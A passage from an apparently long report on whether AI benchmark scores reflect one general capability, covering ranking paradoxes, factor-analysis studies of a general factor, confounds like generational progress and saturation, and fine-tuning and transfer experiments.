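| On four tasks | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| On three tasks | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| On two tasks | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| Wins for models 1, 2 and 3 | 10, 10, 7 | 16, 19, 9 |

Models 1 and 2 are tied at first. Adding model 4 puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16 (the paper misprints the 16 as 17), although the order of models 1, 2 and 3 on each task has not changed. An analyst who tracks ranks over time could mistake the effect of adding a mediocre model for a change in how the leading models perform relative to each other.

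Averaging scores avoids this problem but has another. If a grader replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones, the models should keep the same order on that task, but their scores move closer together, so the task has less influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt measured how far such irrelevant changes could disturb the final ranking in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more diverse a benchmark was, meaning the more differently its tasks ordered the models, the less stable its ranking was. No benchmark combined diversity and stability better than a simple mixture of two useless extremes, one where all tasks give the same order and one where the orders are random.

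Combining different kinds of measurement makes the problem worse. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models on 57 academic subjects by accuracy, response time and answer length. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. A majority vote among the measures therefore ranks the models in a circle, with no best model. They found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

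They also showed that the problem disappears if we can arrange the models along a line so that each measure has a single best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition is sufficient, though not the only one, for majority voting to give a consistent order. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tried. The ECI equation makes a stricter assumption, that the most capable model is the best on every benchmark. If that were exactly true, every reasonable way of combining ranks would give the same order.

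The ECI uses scores rather than ranks, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But a model's ECI value still depends on which other models are in the data, because all the abilities, slopes and difficulties come from one joint fit. Epoch AI notes that values may shift slightly when it adds new results, even for models whose own scores have not changed. The designers of an index could reduce such shifts by choosing benchmarks that agree with one another, but the index would then contain almost no information about any skill on which the leading models differ.

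## Statistical studies of whether benchmark scores share one factor

The ECI equation implies that the most capable model scores highest on every benchmark. No real table of scores fits this exactly, so researchers have tried to measure how close the fit is. They take a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, and look for a small number of factors that could account for those correlations. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor.

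Most studies report the share of the variation that the first component or factor captures. This share depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they agree. If every pair among K tests has correlation r, the first principal component captures

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variation. With r = 0.5, that is 75% for two tests, 62.5% for four and 52.5% for twenty. A share of 60% across twenty tests implies a higher average correlation (0.58) than a share of 65% across four tests (0.53), so the headline percentages of different studies are not directly comparable.

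Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Even a table of random numbers has one component larger than the rest, because some columns correlate by chance. Researchers can use parallel analysis, in which they generate many random tables of the same size and keep only the components of the real data that are larger than their random counterparts.

### The first factor studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large suite of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They extracted three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variation, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Instruction-tuned models, which had extra training in following requests, tended to score higher on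 the reasoning factor (r = 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (r = −0.50). These two differences would partly cancel out in a single index.

The sample was too small to establish the three factors firmly. The analysis scored 0.70 on one standard measure of fit, where 0.95 usually indicates a good fit. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped the tasks similarly. But 21 of the 29 models came from three companies, and many were different sizes of the same system.

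In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. In studies of people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

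Ilić and Gignac's results don't show that language models have a more general intelligence than people. They point out that their tests were very long, with a median of 300 questions, and that models don't get tired or distracted, so little random error weakened the correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also narrow: nine of the 12 scores came from parts of a single exam, MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and none of the 12 involved spatial skills.

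The researchers first planned to fit a model with four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but it produced some negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. Their final model has a general factor, an extra factor for knowledge and reading, and three adjustments for pairs of tests whose scores were more closely correlated than the factors could explain.

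They called the general factor an "ability" and left open whether it is intelligence or only achievement. It may be only achievement because an intelligence test has to present new problems, and language models have trained on vast amounts of text that may include similar ones. A pupil who has practised on hundreds of past papers may do very well in the exam without being good at unfamiliar problems. If the general factor is achievement, a forecaster can use it to predict results on tasks that resemble the training material, but should trust it much less on other tasks.

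In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the components of benchmark scores to make predictions. They collected scores for 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The models came from 21 families, which are groups of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. Within each family whose training compute was known, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that compute (R² above 0.9). They could also use the results of weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. Those predictions depended mainly on programming skill, which suggests that forecasters of agent skills should keep more than the first, general component.

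### One factor or eight

The correlations remain high in more recent tables, which include newer models and harder tests. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and coding were unrelated, the gap would be much wider. Some pairs of benchmarks had only about five models in common, though, so the individual correlations are rough.

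*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. But at a loading of 0.76, the factor leaves 1 − 0.76² = 42% of a benchmark's variation to other skills and noise.

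In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham analyzed the data behind the ECI, keeping benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation, less than in other studies, and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The difference probably comes partly from the wider mix of tests, which included video, games and computer use. The second component, "Claudiness", was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

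Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and averaged the results over three wordings of each task. They found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The factors were fairly stable, rotating by less than 14 degrees when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models. Two models with almost the same Arena rating, 1,322 and 1,316, had clearly different profiles on the eight factors. But some of the factors are weakly supported, such as the one for social and ethical judgement, whose strongest loading was only 0.38.

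These results conflict less than they seem to, because several sets of factors can produce the same correlations. Suppose every test in a table loads 0.8 on a general factor, while coding tests also load +0.4 on a second factor and science tests load −0.4 on it. Two coding tests then correlate at 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, and a coding test and a science test correlate at 0.8² − 0.4² = 0.48.

Replacing the two factors with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, is called a rotation. Coding tests have loadings of 0.85 and 0.28 on the new factors, and science tests have 0.28 and 0.85. The correlations stay the same, at 0.85² + 0.28² = 0.80 between two tests of the same kind and 2 × 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.48 between a coding test and a science test. No scores could therefore show that one version is right and the other wrong, even though the first has a general factor that accounts for 64% of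 the variation and a minor one that accounts for 16%, while the second has a "coding" factor and a "science" factor that account for 40% each.

Maimon and colleagues use uncorrelated factors and favour rotations that make each task depend on as few factors as possible. This tends to divide a general factor among specific skills, so their eight factors are not evidence against a general one. They also compared their results for 13 models with Arena ratings, which reflect users' overall preferences. The average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. A profile of separate skill scores is still more useful for choosing a model for a particular job.

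### Models that improve together

A strong general factor can appear even when the tests have nothing in common, because models get better over time. Suppose three generations of models average 20, 50 and 80 points on each of two unrelated tests. Within a generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model that beats its generation's average on one test is no more likely to beat it on the other.

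If the generations are the same size, the overall average is 50. The generation averages lie 30 points below it, exactly on it and 30 points above it, so the variance between generations is (900 + 0 + 900)/3 = 600. The variance within a generation is 5² = 25. Only the first part is common to both tests, so their correlation is

600 / (600 + 25) = 0.96.

The first component captures (1 + 0.96)/2 = 98% of the variation. Within any one generation the correlation is zero, so the first component captures 50%, the lowest possible share for two tests.

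Predicting a model's score on one test from its score on the other gives a typical error of 25 × √(1 − 0.96²) = 7 points, where 25 is the overall standard deviation. Predicting it from the model's generation alone gives a typical error of 5 points. The correlation of 0.96 comes entirely from progress between generations, so it does not help in choosing between two models from the same year.

The range of models tested affects how closely benchmark rankings match. Epoch AI notes that METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that almost any benchmark will rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other tests.

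Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. Of the 39 models in the study, 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). The first component captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis using each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share fell to 77%. Time therefore accounts for only part of the general factor in these data.

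Developers release large and small models in the same month, so removing a trend over time does not remove differences in size, meaning the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined size directly, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BBH. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size could predict. An ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. Models' scores on this factor rose with size (R² = 0.47), and Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size.

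That conclusion goes too far. An R² of 0.47 means that size leaves more than half of the factor's variation unexplained. When Kearns predicted the top fifth of scores on subtasks left out of the analysis, the mean squared error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.16 using ability estimates from the other subtasks. The main evidence that the factor is a proxy for size is that it splits, into factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, in a model that takes size into account. But this model also uses a logistic curve instead of a straight line, and a version with the logistic curve but without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The choice of curve therefore seems to have split the factor, which is another way the link function affects conclusions about capability.

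### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also tested whether AI models are becoming more specialised. He divided them into four periods and analysed each period separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
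| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the share peaked while the leading developers were all relying on larger models and more data. It fell as they began to specialise, and fell further with the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the last period, a second component seems to separate models that are good at long chains of reasoning from models with broad knowledge.

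If this is right, it counts against any single index, but the last row is very weak evidence. Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models so that the four tests were unrelated, and in one shuffle in twenty the first component still had a share of at least 64%. Such results would be more common with only four models, so the 64% is compatible with a wide range of true values, including no shared factor. Krakauer describes the second factor in this period as only a descriptive observation. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor in any of the seven samples large enough to test.

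The two middle periods provide the stronger evidence. With GPQA Diamond added and seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Each period is fairly short, so progress between generations can explain little of the difference. But the fall came before the reasoning models arrived, so they can't have caused it.

Saturation could also produce a fall of this size, without any change in what the tests measure. For example, four tests might all measure the same ability. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each test adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between any two tests is 15²/(15² + 5²) = 0.90, and the first component captures 92.5% of the variation. If the models later bunch near the top, and the standard deviation of their true scores shrinks to 5 points while the error stays the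 same, the correlation falls to 25/50 = 0.50 and the first component's share to 62.5%. These shares are close to Krakauer's 92% and 64%. Bunching is plausible in the real data, since the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods.

Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill for another. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, and the average was −0.24. Removing the component almost guarantees this result. The component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. With K benchmarks, the average correlation is about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five.

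The correlations for individual pairs are more informative than the average. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). These two pairs also had the highest correlations after Krakauer removed the time trend (0.86 and 0.90), compared with 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Hard reasoning and routine problem-solving may therefore be partly separate skills, but there is little sign that getting better at one makes a model worse at the other.

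### Related models and missing scores

Statistical tests usually assume that each row of a table is an independent case. AI models often aren't independent, because developers release the same system in several sizes and thousands of people publish slightly modified copies of popular models. If a table contains 500 variants of a strong model and 500 variants of a weak one, every benchmark will correlate with every other, but there are only about two independent cases.

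Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their original models for this reason. They got very similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415, which suggests that duplicates didn't create their general factor. But their final filter compared only names and parameter counts, so models with different names and the same training data could remain. Kearns dropped only the models with incomplete results, so the sample of 4,395 probably represents far fewer independent cases, and its correlations are less certain than they would be with 4,395 independent models.

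Missing scores are another problem, because principal component analysis needs a complete table. Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on the tests they took would also score similarly on the tests they didn't take, which is close to what the analysis is meant to test.

Filling in missing scores with predictions can raise the correlation between tests. In a simple example, two tests have a correlation of 0.5, and the scores on each are scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the models have no score on the second test, so an analyst fills each gap with the best prediction, 0.5 times the model's score on the first test. The filled-in scores have a variance of only 0.25, which lowers the variance of all scores on the second test to 0.625. The correlation therefore rises to 0.5/√0.625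 = 0.63.

Krakauer avoided filling in missing scores by leaving out every model with a gap, which removed about half of them. The ECI has no gaps to fill because it uses only the scores that exist. But it can't be used to test for a single ability in this way, because its equation assumes one.

### People and AI models on one scale

A single scale is harder to fit to people and AI models together than to AI models alone. The ECI equation gives each benchmark one difficulty, which is meant to apply to every test-taker, but the tasks that are difficult for people often differ from those that are difficult for AI models.

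Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models and small groups of people three tests from neuropsychology. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a three-by-three grid of patterns. People average 81% on the picture version, according to an earlier study, but nine people got about 44% right when text symbols replaced the pictures. The models did better with text than with pictures.

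In another test, the test-taker must find tokens hidden in boxes without going back to boxes already known to be empty. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a written record of their moves, so the hard part for them was remembering. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, which shows that the models' main difficulty was using information from an image.

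Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests were hard for each model with which were hard for people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well as people match one another, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The other eight models had correlations that were near zero or negative. The human groups had only nine to eleven members, but the gap between these two models and the other eight is large.

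The same study gives weak evidence that standard benchmarks miss a skill tested by the picture version of Raven's matrices. The models' average over all three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but for the picture version alone, the correlation was 0.09. With ten models, a 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the skill could be unrelated to general capability or fairly closely related to it.

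Similar conflicts affect the benchmarks behind the ECI. Most people can solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability scale can't place people above those models on one benchmark and below them on the other. An August 2026 extension of the ECI therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. Its test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It predicted held-out scores better than a one-ability version. It placed the best models of the time above every human group on scientific knowledge, but below the experts on abstract puzzles. A forecast of when AI will reach "human level" on a general index is therefore unclear unless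 it specifies which people and which skill.

The four abilities are also much harder to estimate than a single ability. Only 6% of the table is filled with scores, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different sets of abilities until the analysts added two assumptions, one about how the human groups rank and another that newer models are usually better than their predecessors. Even then, the best models came out above the average adult on abstract puzzles in six of the ten runs and below in the other four.

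### A statistical factor and a causal ability

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, caused this. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the first component of a table of test scores, and its existence is not in doubt. Psychological g is an actual mental capacity that causes the correlations, and psychologists have argued about it for more than a century.

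Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, pointed out in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any such capacity. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities, and each test uses a random 800 of them. Any two tests then share about 640 abilities. If a person's score is the sum of the abilities a test uses, the correlation between two tests is 640/800 = 0.8. A factor analysis of these scores would yield one general factor with a loading of √0.8 = 0.89 on every test, the same result that a single capacity would produce.

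In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, a theory that the correlations arise because abilities start out separate and strengthen each other as they grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. On this theory, a general factor appears over time even though there was no general capacity at the start.

AI models may also show a general factor because they learn from overlapping internet text and because their developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at. Burnham describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores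 would look about the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose a developer trains a model intensively on mathematics. If one ability underlies all the scores, those in law and biology should rise as well. On Thomson's theory, they should rise only as far as those subjects use the same small abilities as mathematics, and the score on an unusual task that uses few of them would hardly change. If mutualism is right, the other skills should improve later, as the model continues to learn. On the contingent explanation, they would not improve until the developer paid to train them too, and broad progress would stop when the spending stopped.

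Why benchmark scores correlate may not matter much for forecasting next year's scores on well-known benchmarks, provided that developers keep working on everything at once. It matters more for forecasting a dangerous skill that no developer is deliberately training and few benchmarks test. That skill should rise with the index if scores correlate because of a shared underlying ability, but a forecaster has no good reason to expect this if they correlate only because developers improve many skills at the same time. More tables of scores are unlikely to show which explanation is right, but an experimenter can train a model on one skill and measure whether its other skills improve.

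## Training experiments that test for a common ability

If one ability lies behind all benchmark scores, training a model only on mathematics should also make it better at planning and medicine, whereas separate skills should not improve together in this way. Burnham of Epoch AI points to precedents for both outcomes. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models were trained only to predict web text and still beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

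Researchers can also give many models the same short training for a test. If the models rank differently across benchmarks because developers prepared them for different tests, this training should make the rankings more similar. If they rank differently because they have different underlying strengths, most of the disagreement should remain.

### Familiarity with the form of a test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Around that time, some developers began mixing questions and answers into their training text, or choosing the text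 by its effect on benchmark scores.

The researchers call this training on the test task. It differs from leaking the test questions, and they don't consider it cheating. They compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and their remedy is to give all 56 models the same extra training, known as fine-tuning. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, a difference that could be due to chance.

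Another experiment deliberately recreated the gap between new and old models. Copies of the older models that were given extra practice beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the real gap. After both groups had the full course of practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

The most revealing test changed only the form of the questions. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) are normally scored without showing the model a list of options, by checking which of four answers it rates as the most likely continuation. In that form, new and old models differed by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Switching MMLU to the form without listed options cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The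 newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there is little evidence that they had more knowledge.

This supports the view that developers' choices drive many scores at once. Training a model on a common format raises its scores on every benchmark that uses that format, which can strengthen correlations between tests of quite different subjects. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model could learn some mathematics from 600,000 worked problems, as well as the format of the test.

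### The same preparation for every model

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science, mathematics or medicine. For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples and then gave it the test. This took 1,464 fine-tuned models.

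The average Kendall's τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks, on average, ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the biggest outlier, a set of factual questions called NQ-Open, the average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, raised the overall average to 0.61.

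The score table also became nearly one-dimensional. The first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone. If all 24 tests were equally correlated, the rise from 70% to 86% would mean that the correlation between any two tests rose from 0.69 to 0.85, and that the variation each test does not share with the others fell by about half, from 31% to 15%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found two main dimensions in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks without equal preparation.

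The agreement doesn't seem to be a by-product of the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, the ranking on this test before any fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at τ = 0.78. The choice of benchmarks may have raised the agreement a little, since the researchers dropped one whose original ranking conflicted with nearly all the others. They attributed the conflict to its unusual prompt.

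Among the models with public figures for training compute, the largest amount was about 5,700 times the smallest, and scores on the first component rose with compute. A single shared ability could explain this result, but so could Thomson's theory of many small abilities, if extra compute gives a model more of all of them. The results do count against the strictest alternative to a single ability, in which developers must do separate work for every skill, because more pretraining on general text appears to improve models' potential on all these tasks together.

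The picture changes when the models are about the same size.

| Parameters | Average τ as released | Average τ after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

At 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks ranked only 64% of model pairs in the same order even after equal training, when chance would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement among models of similar size, because size is the main difference between the models. Some of the disagreement must be noise, which matters more when models score similarly. The rest could be real differences in skill, but the averages don't show how much comes from each. Either way, the nearly one-dimensional table mostly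 describes the difference between small and large models, and is much less useful for the harder comparison between similar ones.

### Whether potential is what a risk forecast needs

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, meaning what it does as released, from its potential, meaning what it can do after training for the task. Potential can be much higher. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared models using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They supplied the correct answer to only one question, which the model practised on first. It then worked through the benchmark's questions without the answers, and earned a reward whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often to that question.

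After training with one labelled example, the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 went from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. A small Gemma model went from 21.9% to 42.3% on diagnosing patients from clinical records. It is very unlikely that either model learned that much mathematics or medicine from one example. Most of the skill was probably there already, and the original test failed to detect it. Practising on the test questions could inflate the scores, but models did almost as well on a half of MATH-500 that they had not practised on.

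Giving every model the same preparation also almost eliminated the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions of it that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored on average 27 points higher than the base model, though some of that difference may be due to different test conditions across papers. Only the DeepSeek-R1-Distill type, which was trained on the worked solutions of a much stronger model, kept its lead. Training can therefore add skill that a little practice does not, but a higher score after training is weak evidence that it did.

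A risk forecast may need a model's performance as released or its potential after further training, depending on who will use the model and what they can do to it. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a low score on a dangerous task at release gives little reassurance. If people can use a model only through a company's website, its performance as released, with good prompting, is closer to what an ordinary user can get. Potential still matters for such a model if someone steals the weights, or if the company's next round of training happens to include similar tasks.

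Measuring potential can also reveal a skill before ordinary test scores do. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until they reached about 10²² operations of training compute. After practice on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a twentieth as much. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses this kind of shift to estimate when larger models will show a skill without special practice. On one grammar test, even the weakest model in the study showed the skill after full fine-tuning.

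There are two obstacles to using this method for dangerous skills. First, fine-tuning needs suitable examples, and many benchmarks have no training set. The choice of examples also affects the result. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on four different sets of 1,000 worked solutions, its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points. Second, agreement between rankings doesn't show how well any model performs. If model A has more potential than model B on 24 ordinary tests, a forecaster has reason to expect A to be ahead on a dangerous task as well, but still doesn't know whether A can complete it.

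### Training on mathematics alone

Transfer experiments test the two explanations more directly by training a model on one skill and measuring the others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right.

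| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
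| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Telling facts from inventions | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised all twelve scores, which looks like good evidence for a common ability. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems raised the mathematics average almost as much (from 27.7 to 49.8, compared with 53.8 after reinforcement learning), but it lowered seven of the twelve scores. A single ability cannot rise and fall at once, so fine-tuning must have changed at least one other thing.

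The supervised model's score of 2.3% on HaluEval probably reflects how it answers. The benchmark asks whether a text is factual, so guessing should earn about 50%, and a score this low suggests that the model mostly failed to give an answer the grader could use. When Huan and colleagues asked it for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, it filled its response with words like "wait" and "alternatively", as if it were working through a hard problem. They also found that 158 of the supervised model's words or word pieces had changed in rank from the base model, compared with 14 for the reinforcement-learning model.

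Format may also explain some of the gains. The base model's 10.7% on ACPBench is less than random guessing would earn on a multiple-choice test with nine or fewer options, so the jump to 65.4% can't be all planning skill. On the four reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the average from 30.2 to 51.0 (misprinted in the paper as 60.0), a gain of 21 points. Without ACPBench, the gain is 9.5 points, compared with 26 in mathematics, which is still real transfer but much less than the 21-point gain suggests.

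Another experiment shows how easily gains from learning the answer format can be mistaken for transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The base model had scored so low largely because it did not put its answers in the expected format. The 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from fine-tuning.

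Later studies have weakened the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer from supervised fine-tuning with a short training schedule like Huan's, but not with longer training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on suitable data can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks. A failure to transfer after one short training run is therefore weak evidence that the skills are separate.

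### Transfer that runs in one direction

If one ability were behind all the scores, training that raised it should have similar effects whatever the subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics, code, general reasoning or SQL (a language for querying databases), and calculates their guaranteed minimum accuracy in each of the other areas. Training on mathematics raised the minimum for general reasoning by 25.9 points. Training on SQL lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4.0 points, and no training in another area brought the minimum for SQL up to 13%. Actual accuracy could have changed by different amounts, but the pattern fits partly overlapping skills better than a single ability.

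*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a different kind of asymmetry in small Qwen and Llama models. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another AI model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. But rewarding answers that matched a known solution helped open-ended writing much less, whichever prompts the researchers used. Chat requests are unlikely to teach new mathematics, so both kinds of training more likely taught the models to make better use of mathematics they had already learned from text, as in Wang and Heckel's experiments.

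Evidence on the choice of training data is also mixed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the closest ones. We would expect the improvement in its title if developers had to train each skill separately. But *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found almost no relationship between a fine-tuning dataset's similarity to a test and the gain on that test. The correlation was 0.11, which could be due to chance. However, the similarity measure compared the language of the texts, and two texts can require the same skill without looking alike.

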